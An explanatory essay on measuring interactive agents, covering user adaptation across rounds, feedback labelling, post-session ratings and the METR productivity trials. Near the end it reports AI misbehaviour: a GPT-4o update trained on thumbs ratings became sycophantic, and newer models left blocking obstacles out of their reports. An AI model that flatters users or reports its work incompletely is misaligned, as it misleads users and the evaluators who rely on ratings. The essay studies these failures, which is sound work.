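Gul and Artzi (2024), in *COGEN*, used a reference game with ten abstract shapes. The model sometimes described a shape for a human to pick and sometimes picked one from a human's description. They ran four rounds with a fixed group of workers, for $12,980. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had humans describe several shapes over multiple turns, and the model had to select exactly those. Their best system ran for six rounds. Both studies redeployed the first version in the last round:

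| Study | First version, first round | First version, last round | Latest version, last round | Users' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi | 66.7% | 70.4% | 83.6% | 22% |
| Kojima and colleagues | 44.8% | 45.1% | 79.4% | 1% |
| Gul and Artzi, model picks | 53.3% | 53.7% | 72.8% | 2% |
| Gul and Artzi, model describes | 52.0% | 54.6% | 78.1% | 10% |
| Chen, Gul and colleagues | 31% | 33% | 82% | 4% |

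(The last column splits the gain in the same way as the CerealBar calculation, so it has the same gap for new users.)

Adaptation was small in all of these studies. The follower study may have the largest share partly by chance and partly because CerealBar leaders could choose what to ask for as well as how to word it. In the other three studies, a program chose the cards or shapes, so users could change only how they described or interpreted them. People using a coding agent have even more freedom than CerealBar leaders to avoid tasks it does badly, so I expect adaptation to matter more there.

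Gul and Artzi also designed their game to limit adaptation. Speakers never saw which shape their partner had picked, and listeners never saw the correct answer. All four studies come from Yoav Artzi's group at Cornell and used paid workers playing games, so they provide little evidence about people who use an agent for months in their own work.

The choice of measure can also change how fast an agent appears to improve. In the multi-turn study, the share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%. When Chen, Gul and colleagues had workers annotate single turns, the share in which the model did exactly what a human would have done rose only from 31% to 53%. Players can correct a wrong selection on a later turn, so a moderate improvement on single turns can produce a much larger one over whole games.

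### Running several versions at once

Redeploying an old agent at the end is one way to control for adaptation, and running all the agents side by side from the start is another. Suhr and Artzi ran agents side by side in a second experiment, which compared five ways of training the follower over five rounds and cost $16,769. They gave each worker a random order of agents to cycle through from game to game. They kept 200 games per variant in each round. If a variant had more, they kept each worker's earlier games, so heavy players had less influence.

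| Variant | Accuracies that set it apart |
|---|---|
| Feedback also credited to nearby actions that received none | 80.3% in round 3, 81.0% in round 4 |
| Feedback credited only to the action it followed | 78.1% in round 3 |
| Negative feedback discarded | 76.8% in round 4 |
| About a quarter of the initial human games | 34.8% in round 1, 64.2% in round 5 |
| More human games instead of feedback | Similar to the first variant, but ran for only three rounds |

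The first round had only two different agents because four of the variants started from the same human data. The fourth variant started far behind and improved fastest, but its users had to use an agent that failed about two-thirds of the time.

Users gained experience with all the variants together, so their adaptation can't easily explain a difference between two variants in the same round. It can still explain part of each variant's gain across rounds, including the fourth variant's 29-point gain.

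The differences between the stronger variants warrant some caution. Discarding negative feedback lowered the score by 4.2 points in round four, about three standard errors if the published margins are single standard errors, as they appear to be in the long study. That variant also had more reboots and less positive feedback, which is consistent with the lower score. The 2.2-point advantage of spreading feedback to nearby actions is only about 1.6 standard errors. Suhr and Artzi call it significant, but also say the simpler method soon caught up.

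Gul and Artzi used a similar design, in which every worker played each variant equally often and in random order. Chen, Gul and colleagues also gave concurrent systems the same set of games, so that none of them got easier pictures. When every user plays with every version, differences in users' skill largely cancel out, but users who switch agents every few minutes have little chance to adapt to any of them. Jahani and colleagues kept each person on one model, and those with DALL-E 3 wrote prompts that were 24% longer. An evaluator who wants to know how well people will do once they have adapted to a new version should therefore keep each user on one version for a while.

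### Recent deployments and changing agents

Commercial developers can run such comparisons on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these between August 2024 and April 2025, and compared each with the version before it in a seven-day A/B test, an experiment that randomly assigns users to different versions. The tests measured how much people used the chatbot, not whether it followed instructions, but the same design would work for accuracy.

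If $u_v$ stands for the users as they are in round $v$, a chain of such tests splits the total change like this:

$$A(V,u_V)-A(1,u_1)=\sum_{v=2}^{V}\big[A(v,u_v)-A(v-1,u_v)\big]+\sum_{v=2}^{V}\big[A(v-1,u_v)-A(v-1,u_{v-1})\big]$$

The tests measure the first sum, the change in engagement when the version changes and the users stay the same. The second sum is the change in engagement with an unchanged version as its users change. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the total growth in engagement was "not entirely attributable to model updates".

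Their twelfth version shows why a control is needed even when the trend is good. It barely changed the share of people using the chatbot, but reduced how much they used it by 2.9%. Engagement still trended upwards across the series, so the trend alone could have hidden the bad version. This version had a 70.7% win rate in comparisons on user conversations judged by an automatic model of user preferences, well above the usual range.

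Errors add up when each version is compared only with its predecessor, although this method spares users from very old agents. With 800 judged instructions per version, as in CerealBar, one comparison has a 95% margin of error of about three points. The sum of ten such comparisons has a margin of about ten points, while a direct comparison of the first and last versions still has a margin of about three. It is therefore worth keeping one old version available and occasionally giving it a small share of users, for as long as it works with current tools.

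Some newer agents have no fixed versions to compare. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) considers agents that can update their model weights, memories or skills after every task. If an agent builds up a memory of each user, it changes as the user gains experience, and no comparison over time can separate the two effects. An evaluator could instead save a copy of the agent at the start and send it a random share of later tasks.

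Simulated users don't learn, so they can't adapt to the agent. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026), simulated users with fixed personas teach an agent their preferences, and a separate phase tests it without feedback. Any improvement must come from the agent, but the experiment can't show how real users would adapt.

### Recording experience and looking repeatedly

Evaluators should log who wrote each instruction, how many sessions that person had completed, and which agent versions they had used. These records won't help much if everyone starts in round one, because user experience and agent version then increase together. Bringing in some new users each round and randomly assigning them to old and new versions would separate the two effects and cover the combination of experience and version that CerealBar didn't test.

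Logging user identities also helps explain odd trends. In the multi-turn study, instructions to the best system became simpler at first, then longer and more varied in the later rounds. Chen, Gul and colleagues traced the reversal to three unusual workers. Logging task types helps in a similar way. When Kojima and colleagues brought back their first model, its completion rate fell slightly on plans with one, two or three cards, but its overall rate rose by 0.3 points, so the mix of plans must have become a little easier.

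The more rounds a study has, the more likely it is that a chance difference will look like a real gain. If a developer tests each of eleven equally good versions against its predecessor at the usual 5% level, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Checking a single A/B test five times as its data comes in, and stopping at the first significant result, raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 14%. Picking the version with the highest score also tends to overstate how good that version is. Among eleven equally good versions measured with a standard error of 1.1 points, the top one will look about 1.7 points better than it is, on average.

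Evaluators can deal with this by fixing the number of rounds in advance or by using a stricter threshold. Suhr and Artzi chose five rounds for their second experiment because the trends in the long study were clear by round five. Gul and Artzi stopped after four rounds partly because the differences were already large. Stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect, but the gap they found was far larger than chance could produce. In the last round, with 3,500 games per role, their full system led the baseline by 15 to 17 points.

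Collecting new data after choosing a system also makes its measured accuracy less likely to reflect luck. Chen, Gul and colleagues tried six systems for three rounds and continued only with the best one. Its lead at that point may have been partly luck, but the 82% success rate comes from games played three rounds later. The CerealBar redeployment was a similar test on new data, and the last agent's accuracy held up.

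## Feedback users give while the agent works

Judging a round costs money and covers only a sample of the instructions. Users' reactions are far more plentiful. CerealBar leaders pressed approve and disapprove buttons throughout each game, and Suhr and Artzi used these presses to train the next agent. The presses could also measure how well the agent is doing, as long as it is clear which action each one refers to and users don't change their reasons for pressing.

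### From button presses to labels

People take a moment to react, so a press that comes just after an action starts is probably about the previous action. Suhr and Artzi therefore move every press back by 0.2 seconds and assign it to the action that was on screen at that time. An approval counts as +1 and a disapproval as −1. The label for action $i$ is the sign of the sum:

$$r_i = \operatorname{sgn} \sum \{\, f_j : t_i < s_j - 0.2 \le t_{i+1} \,\}$$

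As before, $t_i$ is when the leader starts to see the action and $s_j$ is the time of a press. An action gets no label if there are no presses or if they cancel out.

Leaders often wait to see where the follower is heading before they react. An unlabeled action therefore takes the label of the next labeled action, if there is one within the next eight actions. Disapproval of a stop does not apply to earlier unlabeled actions, presumably because a follower that stops too early may have done everything right until then.

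Two further rules remove doubtful labels. If the follower steps on a card and the leader disapproves, the first rule excludes the later actions in that execution. If the leader approves a step that makes the selected cards an invalid set, the second rule excludes that step and doesn't carry its label back to earlier actions.

The invented trace from the first section, for "turn right and get the blue circle", works out like this:

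| Start (seconds) | Action | Presses after the shift | Label from presses | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | turn right | none | none | +1, carried back |
| 0.9 | forward | approve at 1.2 | +1 | +1 |
| 1.8 | forward, onto a red card | disapprove at 2.1 and 2.3 | −1 | −1 |
| 2.7 | forward, onto the blue circle | none | none | left out |
| 3.6 | stop | none | none | left out |

The agent learns nothing from the step onto the blue circle, the card the leader asked for. Suppose the leader had also pressed approve at 2.8 seconds, just as the follower set off for that card. The shift would move this press to 2.6 seconds and count it towards the red card. The red card's label would still be −1, but if the leader had disapproved only once, the two presses would have canceled out.

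A delay of 0.2 seconds is short for someone who has to recognize a mistake before pressing, so some presses probably label the action after the mistake. Carrying labels back partly makes up for this, because the earlier action also gets the label.

Users' presses alone labeled 63.1% of actions, and carrying those labels back to earlier actions raised this to 82.2%. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 random instructions by hand and found that about 7.0% of labels were wrong. Carrying labels back didn't increase the error rate, so the added labels seem to be about as accurate as the direct ones.

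The 7% error rate may not hold for disapprovals, because the published figure doesn't separate them from approvals. In the last round, leaders approved 60.3% of actions and disapproved 4.7%, so only about 7% of direct labels were disapprovals. In principle, nearly all of those could be wrong without pushing the overall error rate above 7%. Disapprovals must have carried some information, though, since the agent learned more slowly without them.

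### Whether the trends can replace accuracy

| | First round | Last round | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions approved | 44.9% | 60.3% | +34% |
| Actions disapproved | 10.1% | 4.7% | −53% |
| Instructions rebooted | 15.2% | 8.7% | −43% |
| Instructions failed (estimated) | 33.3% | 17.9% | −46% |

Disapprovals, reboots and failures all fell by roughly half. Approvals and accuracy both rose by 15.4 percentage points, but the match is a coincidence, since approvals are a share of actions and accuracy is a share of instructions.

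Some of the agreement arises because every reboot counts as both a failure and a disapproval, and reboots make up nearly half of the failures in both rounds. If leaders became more reluctant to reboot, the reboot rate would fall, and the disapproval rate probably would too, even if the agent stayed the same.

Leaders also pressed more often. If few actions received both kinds of press, the share of actions with any feedback rose from about 55% to 65%, and the share of those that were approved rose from 82% to 93%. If leaders had kept pressing on 55% of actions, they would have approved only about 51% of all actions. So roughly nine points of the 15.4-point increase came from more frequent pressing.

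A better agent may have given leaders more to approve, but they also had other reasons to give feedback. Experts could lose their 50% higher bonuses if they fell below the 75% feedback requirement. A single press during an execution counted toward that requirement, although the written guidelines called for "at least a few signals per instruction". Workers also knew that their feedback would train later agents, so some may have approved a mediocre execution to encourage the follower.

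Redeploying the first agent could be used to check for such habits. Its accuracy was 3.7 points higher than in the first round, so a much larger rise in approvals would suggest that leaders had become more generous. Suhr and Artzi report accuracy and game scores for that comparison, but not how often leaders approved.

### Users who misjudge success

Research on spoken dialogue systems shows how much users' standards can shift. Users in these studies judged the system at the end of a phone call, but the researchers also wanted to use these judgments to train a system and track its progress.

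For *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction* (2011), Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues collected 2,960 calls from 252 paid users over 24 days. The system gave information about restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. Each caller had a task, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. After the call, callers pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system at first chose its actions at random, and it learned from each of these ratings. Because the researchers knew each caller's task, they could also check whether the system had provided everything it required.

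| System | Calls rated successful | Tasks completed | Completed tasks rated successful | Incomplete tasks rated successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 36.3% | 17.7% | 80% | 26% |
| Learning from callers | 76.9% | 53.8% | 94% | 57% |
| Trained on simulated users | 85.7% | 63.7% | 94% | 68% |

Callers recognized 74% of failures (their specificity) with the random system but only 32% with the one trained on simulated users. Gašić and colleagues suggest that failures are easy to spot when a system behaves irrationally, and that callers lean towards "success" when it behaves sensibly. If callers had judged the trained system as they judged the random one, they would have rated about 60% of its calls successful instead of 85.7%. Correcting the 85.7% with callers' error rates from the random system would give an impossible completion rate of 111%.

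Ratings and completed tasks rose together early in the learning run but diverged around the 1,500th call, which a developer with only the ratings couldn't have seen.

But some of these verdicts may have been fair to the system. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a caller who is assigned to get a restaurant's phone number and address but asks only for the number. The system did everything the caller asked, even though the assigned task is incomplete. Such cases are probably more common with a good system, so they could explain part of the rise from 26% to 68%.

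### Filtering verdicts and asking for fewer

In *On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (2013), Gašić, Breslin and colleagues trained a system only on calls where the caller's judgment of success matched the check against the assigned task, which left 1,081 of 1,274 calls. The system learned smoothly and reached a 96.8% success rate in tests, compared with 93.5% for the better of two systems trained on simulated users.

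This filter works for training but would distort a measurement. It would keep about 70% of the calls from the 2011 learning run, and 72% of those would be successes, although callers completed only 53.8% of all tasks. The filter also requires knowing the user's task, which is not known for ordinary users. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) reports that even paid callers failed to follow their assigned task exactly at least 20% of the time. Su and colleagues instead trained a neural network on simulated calls with known goals and used it to rate real calls. This required no judgments from callers, but it did require building a simulated user.

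After each call, the 2016 system used a statistical model to estimate the probability that the caller would report success. After an initial period in which it asked more often, the system requested the caller's verdict only if this probability was between 15% and 85%, and otherwise relied on the model's prediction. The model also allowed for random mistakes in the verdicts. Over 850 calls, the system needed only about 150 verdicts. In the last 350 of those calls, callers rated 90.9% successful, compared with 87.1% for a system that learned from every verdict.

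The model would have been a poor monitor, though. Callers considered 204 of the 2,096 calls without a request to be failures, and the model recognized only 52% of these. An evaluator relying on its predictions would estimate a failure rate of 5%, when the callers' verdicts put it at almost 10%. Averaging the requested verdicts wouldn't give the overall failure rate either, because they come from the calls that the model found hardest to classify, so an evaluator would also need verdicts from a random sample of calls. Allowing for random mistakes doesn't correct for leniency that callers share, since a model trained on lenient verdicts will learn to be lenient too.

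Members of the public sometimes mislead the system, which paid callers had little reason to do. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers review people's messages to BlenderBot 3, a public chatbot. The crowdworkers rated 31% of the messages as poor, and 42% of the poor ones as rude or inappropriate.

Ju and colleagues also simulated users who labeled messages as safe or unsafe, to see how bad labels would affect a classifier trained on them. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all users were honest and 31% when half were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. Removing individual labels that disagreed with a model's predictions reduced the error to 19%. Removing users who disagreed too often, along with the remaining suspicious labels, reduced it to 12%.

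The same method raised the error from 21% to 28% when trolls submitted only subtly unsafe messages and labeled them all safe. Even with ordinary trolls, only 54% of the examples it removed came from trolls. An evaluator who filtered an agent's users this way might remove honest people whose tasks were unusually hard, which would make the agent look better than it is.

### Verdicts in the next message

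Chatbots and coding agents rarely have a button for rating each action, but users' next messages often show whether they approved. Chen and colleagues used such messages from the multi-turn reference game to train their model without asking anyone for feedback. After a wrong selection, for example, a speaker might type "no that is a bird, try again". The original model, before any training on the game, used these messages to label the preceding selection positive or negative. Its prompt listed cues such as "no" and "undo" for negative feedback, and "good" or moving on to the next stage for positive feedback.

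Over 90% of the positive labels were correct if neutral reactions count as positive, but about 15% of all labels were false negatives. In one case, the speaker had moved on to the next shape and the model classified this as a complaint. False negatives do little harm in training, where they mostly waste good examples, but they would make a measured success rate too low.

People found these reactions easy to read. Three annotators agreed in 93% of cases on whether the speaker was satisfied, compared with 85% on whether the selection was correct and 65% on exactly what the model should have selected. Their annotations also allow a direct comparison of feedback with accuracy:

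| Partner | Selection exactly right | Speaker satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 30.7% | 33.0% |
| After three rounds of training | 47.2% | 47.5% |
| After five rounds | 46.7% | 49.4% |
| After six rounds | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Initial model, brought back at the end | 31.7% | 34.6% |
| Human | 79.1% | 78.4% |

The two measures stayed within three points of each other. Satisfaction with the initial model barely changed when it was brought back, so speakers don't seem to have become more generous. This is good evidence that feedback can track accuracy, but the conditions were favorable. The game showed wrong selections in red, so speakers could hardly overlook a mistake, whereas callers to the restaurant system had to remember what they still needed. Both measures also came from the same annotation task, which may have brought them closer together.

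The method gives no label to the last action in a game, because no message follows it. In a successful game, that action is always good. A user who leaves after a chatbot's answer may be satisfied or may have given up.

Open-ended conversations are harder to interpret. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied logs from WildChat, which gave people free access to GPT models, and from LMSYS, a site where people compare chatbots. In 34 random WildChat conversations, they found feedback, most of it negative, in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards.

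These counts depend on a broad definition of feedback. Liu and colleagues include requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?", reasoning that the first answer wasn't fully satisfactory. But the user may have been happy with the plot and thought of the labels afterward. If every such request counted as a failure, an agent would score worse with users who build on its work step by step.

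Automatic detection was also weak. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Current models would probably do better, but feedback is harder to detect in open conversation than in the reference game. Nearly every message in the game is a reaction to the last selection, so a model only has to tell approval from complaint, while in open conversation it must first decide whether the user is reacting at all.

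Even clear praise can be misleading. In the LMSYS logs, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules, and users praised harmful answers to encourage more of them. In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise had the highest average quality.

The content of users' complaints was less useful than one might expect. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite criticized answers, using either the user's complaint or the original request alone. An automatic scoring model scored the complaint-based version higher in only 48% of the LMSYS cases, even when given the complaint. Training the small model Vicuna on the complaint-based answers raised its score on short questions from 6.1 to 6.7 but lowered its score on a harder set from 26.0 to 24.5.

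Whether a user replies is an even less direct signal. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), choosing chatbot messages that were likely to get a reply produced more controversial messages than choosing by any other signal tested, possibly because controversial messages provoked people into answering. Choosing for signs of joy as well as a long conversation cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. A long conversation with a coding agent is also ambiguous because the user may be making progress or repeatedly asking for the same fix.

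## Ratings given after the session

Developers can also ask users to rate the agent once it has finished. Nobody then has to guess what a follow-up message means, and the rating covers the agent's last action too. But users answer from memory and can only take into account the problems they noticed.

### What the question asks

CerealBar leaders rated their agreement with statements, callers to the Cambridge restaurant system answered yes or no, and OpenHands users give stars. The same session can rate well on one of these measures and badly on another. A user whose coding agent fixed a bug only after an hour and four corrections could truthfully report success and still give two stars, because each user decides how much speed, effort and correctness count toward the star rating. The CerealBar statement that the follower completed all its tasks is narrower, but leaders still had to decide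 whether a task that took two attempts counted as completed.

Wording can change the answers a lot. In early 2026, METR (2026), a research organization that measures AI capabilities, asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools increased the value of their work. One of three versions of the question asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Another asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three versions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, even though METR had designed two of them to be roughly equivalent. The median answer to a question about speed was 3 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that AI builds quickly but matters little to the project.

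A rating also depends on when the user gives it. A user who rates a coding agent as soon as it stops may have seen only its summary, and may not find the bugs until a week later. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) describes a model in which satisfaction changes during a conversation, and each judgment depends on the latest events and on earlier judgments. If users judge this way, a mistake at the end of a session could lower the rating more than one at the start, when the agent still has time to recover.

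The same answers can look excellent or mediocre depending on the rating scale and the cutoff that evaluators choose when they report results. In *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), 146 people used chatbots to plan trips, meals, gifts and ways to learn new skills. After each of 2,124 conversations, the users rated the practical utility of the answers from 0 (unrealistic) to 2 (ready to carry out). They gave a 2 in 59% of conversations and a 1 in 39%. An evaluator could therefore report that 98% of conversations were at least partly useful, or that 41% fell short of the top rating.

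Questionnaires also reach users who would otherwise give no feedback. In 72% of these conversations, users typed no approval or criticism of the chatbot's answers, and they typed criticism in only about 3%. An evaluator relying on follow-up messages would have missed most of the people with mild reservations.

### Why the CerealBar ratings rose so steeply

Between the first and last rounds, the share of games in which leaders agreed that the follower had completed all its tasks rose from 27.7% to 59.8%. This 32-point gain was about twice the 15.4-point gain in accuracy.

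Part of the reason is arithmetic. If an agent carries out each instruction correctly with probability $p$, and failures are independent, the chance of no failures in a session of $n$ instructions is $p^n$. The two published accuracies give these shares of perfect sessions:

| Instructions in the session | At 66.7% accuracy | At 82.1% accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 82.1% | 15.4 |
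| 3 | 29.7% | 55.3% | 25.7 |
| 5 | 13.2% | 37.3% | 24.1 |
| 14 | 0.3% | 6.3% | 6.0 |

With three instructions, the share of perfect sessions rises much faster than accuracy. With fourteen, it hardly moves because almost every session still contains a failure. But for a very accurate agent, going from 95% to 98% accuracy would raise the share of perfect fourteen-instruction sessions from 49% to 75%.

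For CerealBar's games of about fourteen instructions, the model comes much closer to the real ratings if leaders counted a task as completed even if it took two attempts. At 66.7% accuracy, at least one of two attempts succeeds 88.9% of the time. Because some instructions are repeats, fourteen instructions cover about ten tasks, and the follower would complete all of them in about 30% of games. At 82.1% accuracy, it would do so in about 68% of games.

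Both results are fairly close to the real ratings. For the starting agent in the second experiment, which was 34.8% accurate, the calculation gives about 1% of games rated positively, and Suhr and Artzi report 2%. Clustered failures could produce a similar pattern, so the match doesn't prove that leaders reasoned this way. But it does mean that nobody could work out the gain in accuracy from the ratings without also knowing how many instructions each game contained and which mistakes leaders were willing to forgive.

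### Predicting satisfaction with PARADISE

The 1997 PARADISE framework was an early attempt to identify what affects users' ratings. Walker and colleagues illustrate the problem with two train-timetable systems. One asks callers to confirm each detail, while the other continues unless callers correct it. For the same trip, the first takes 23 utterances and the second takes 10. Both callers get the right train, so task success is identical, but they are unlikely to be equally happy.

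The framework models performance, its estimate of user satisfaction, as task success minus the costs of the conversation:

$$\text{performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_{i} w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

$\kappa$ measures how well the information exchanged matches what the task required, corrected for chance agreement. Each $c_i$ is a quantity to minimize, such as the number of utterances or the number spent repairing misunderstandings. The function $\mathcal{N}$ converts each quantity into standard deviations from its average, which makes the weights comparable. To find the weights $\alpha$ and $w_i$, an evaluator collects satisfaction ratings from test users and fits a linear regression to them. The formula can then predict satisfaction with new conversations without further ratings.

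Walker and colleagues demonstrate this with invented data for 16 users:

$$\text{performance} = 0.40\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - 0.78\,\mathcal{N}(\text{repairs})$$

In this example, the cautious agent is more successful, with an average $\kappa$ of 0.83 against 0.66, but it averages 27 repair utterances against 10. Compared with the other agent, its greater success adds about 0.19 to its score under the formula, and its extra repairs subtract about 1.07, so the less successful agent scores much higher. The formula accounts for 92% of the variation in the ratings, but this is not evidence that the method works, because the data are invented.

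Later tests of PARADISE on real systems had mixed results. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* reports that a model fitted to one system's data and tested on others predicted ratings much better for TOOT, a train-schedule system, than for ANNIE, a system for voice dialing and messages. The model also failed to distinguish between groups of users. Walker and colleagues had themselves warned against applying one set of weights to other agents or tasks. Even so, the 2021 review *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* describes PARADISE as still widely used as a baseline.

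A further weakness, which matters more for today's agents, is that the regression captures only what affects ratings. If callers don't notice that a departure time is wrong, such errors barely lower their ratings, and the regression gives task success a small weight. A developer who followed the formula would then neglect correctness because users couldn't check it. The success measure also doesn't account for the quality of a correct answer, so an agent that suggests a slow local train scores as well as one that finds the express.

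### Feeling faster and being faster

Users find it especially hard to judge how their work would have gone without the agent. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial at METR that tested this. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI use.

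| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The developers logged their own times, so poor timekeeping on individual tasks probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who finished in two hours with AI couldn't see that the task would have taken about 100 minutes without it. Only the comparison between randomly assigned tasks could show that. Experts in economics and machine learning predicted reductions in completion time of 39% and 38%, which were no more accurate than the developers' estimates.

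The 19% slowdown, with an interval from 2% to 39%, is now an old result. The developers worked between February and June 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In August 2025, METR began a larger experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

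METR nevertheless thinks it likely that AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the new estimates are too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while waiting, so the time spent on a task was hard to define.

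As people become more reluctant to work without AI, controlled comparisons get harder to run and questionnaires become more tempting. But there are some signs that respondents to METR's 2026 survey exaggerated their gains. METR examined seven people who had reported at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. It could see published work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier trial.

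When a study compares two models, nobody has to work without AI. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The comparison measures how much more the newer model helps than the older one, but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

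### Failures users do not see

A user can't mark an agent down for a failure they don't know about. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that the new models sometimes didn't mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The new models omitted these obstacles more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra in two of OpenAI's tests, but extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

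Ratings can favor the less honest agent. Suppose the missing file contained last month's sales, and the agent wrote a sales report without them. A user might give the report five stars because it looks complete. The same user might give it three if the agent admitted the gap, although the report would be no worse and the warning would be useful.

More detailed questions wouldn't solve this, because the user would know no more when answering them. *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents* (Bellos, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines ratings with recordings. Twelve people made tea, sandwiches and a dessert quesadilla and applied a tourniquet, sometimes with instructions from an AI agent in an augmented-reality headset. In the paper's framework, users rate qualities such as clarity, ease of use and satisfaction, while the recordings are used to measure success, completion time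 and errors, including errors the user never noticed. For example, a user could rate the tourniquet instructions as clear but leave the tourniquet too loose to stop the bleeding.

The participants also did the tasks without help and with paper instructions, so Bellos and colleagues could measure the agent's contribution instead of asking people to imagine how they would have managed alone.

For a coding agent, evaluators could use test runs, security reviews and later bug reports in place of video. They can check a random sample rather than every session. If they find hidden failures in 12 of 100 sampled five-star sessions, they can estimate that 7% to 20% of all five-star sessions contain one, provided that their checks are reliable.

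### Training on ratings

Hidden failures become a bigger problem when developers train an agent on ratings, because the agent can learn to please users without doing better work. OpenAI (2025) described a related failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

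The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting such behavior. It also acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings, so how much they contributed is uncertain.

OpenAI's checks before release had looked good, including a small A/B test in which users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of the evaluations behind that decision specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

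A quick thumbs-up may well show that a user liked an answer, but it is a poor guide to whether months of such answers would be good for them. Once ratings are part of the reward, higher ratings are no longer independent evidence that the agent has improved. The CerealBar agreement statements were not used in training, so the rise in agreement is somewhat more independent evidence than the rise in approvals, although the same leaders supplied both. The judges' verdicts on recorded executions are more independent still.

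### When to rely on ratings

Despite these problems, users know things about their goals that nobody else does. An outsider can see that a travel plan has clear steps, but wouldn't know that the user hates early flights. In the planning study, Wang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o assess whether the chatbots' suggestions offered concrete steps that a user could act on. GPT-4o gave its highest rating to 96% of the conversations with human users. The users gave full marks for practical utility in only 59%, though that question was somewhat different. People who checked a sample of GPT-4o's ratings agreed with 94% of them, so human outsiders would probably have been just as generous.

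Satisfaction is also an outcome in itself. People may abandon an accurate agent if it constantly interrupts them or takes ten messages to do a simple job. A rating is the right measure of whether instructions were clear, the agent was pleasant to work with, and the user would want to use it again. It can also be a good measure of success when the user knows what they wanted and can see the whole result, such as a birthday poem.

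A rating is only a proxy when users can't easily check what they are rating, such as whether code is secure, whether a research summary is accurate or how much time an agent saved. In some of these cases, it may help to ask someone other than the user. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers or productivity researchers about gains from AI, because their answers may be less biased than those of the employees using it. For individual tasks, an evaluator can also ask how the user checked the result, and count "I ran it on last year's data" as stronger evidence than "it looked fine".

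## Estimating satisfaction when few users rate

On the OpenHands platform, users left about 95% of sessions unrated. To compensate, Chen and colleagues used PULSE, a method that predicts the missing ratings with a model and uses the existing ratings to correct the model's errors. They report that this made their comparisons of agents much more precise. However, the reported gain is larger than their model could have produced, and the method assumes that users who rate resemble those who don't.

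### The OpenHands experiments

The platform's 15,000 users rated 1,747 of their more than 36,000 sessions. The mean rating was 4.07 stars. If a user rated several work segments in one session, Chen and colleagues averaged the ratings.

Session logs are too long for a model to learn from when so few are rated, so Chen and colleagues reduced each session to 15 features. To choose the features, they asked language models what distinguished highly rated sessions from poorly rated ones, and experts merged and refined the suggestions.

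| What the features describe | Features |
|---|---|
| The user (2) | Sentiment, number of messages |
| The agent (8) | Type of task, and whether the agent misunderstood the request, ignored an instruction, did too little analysis, testing or debugging, left the work incomplete, or added things nobody had asked for |
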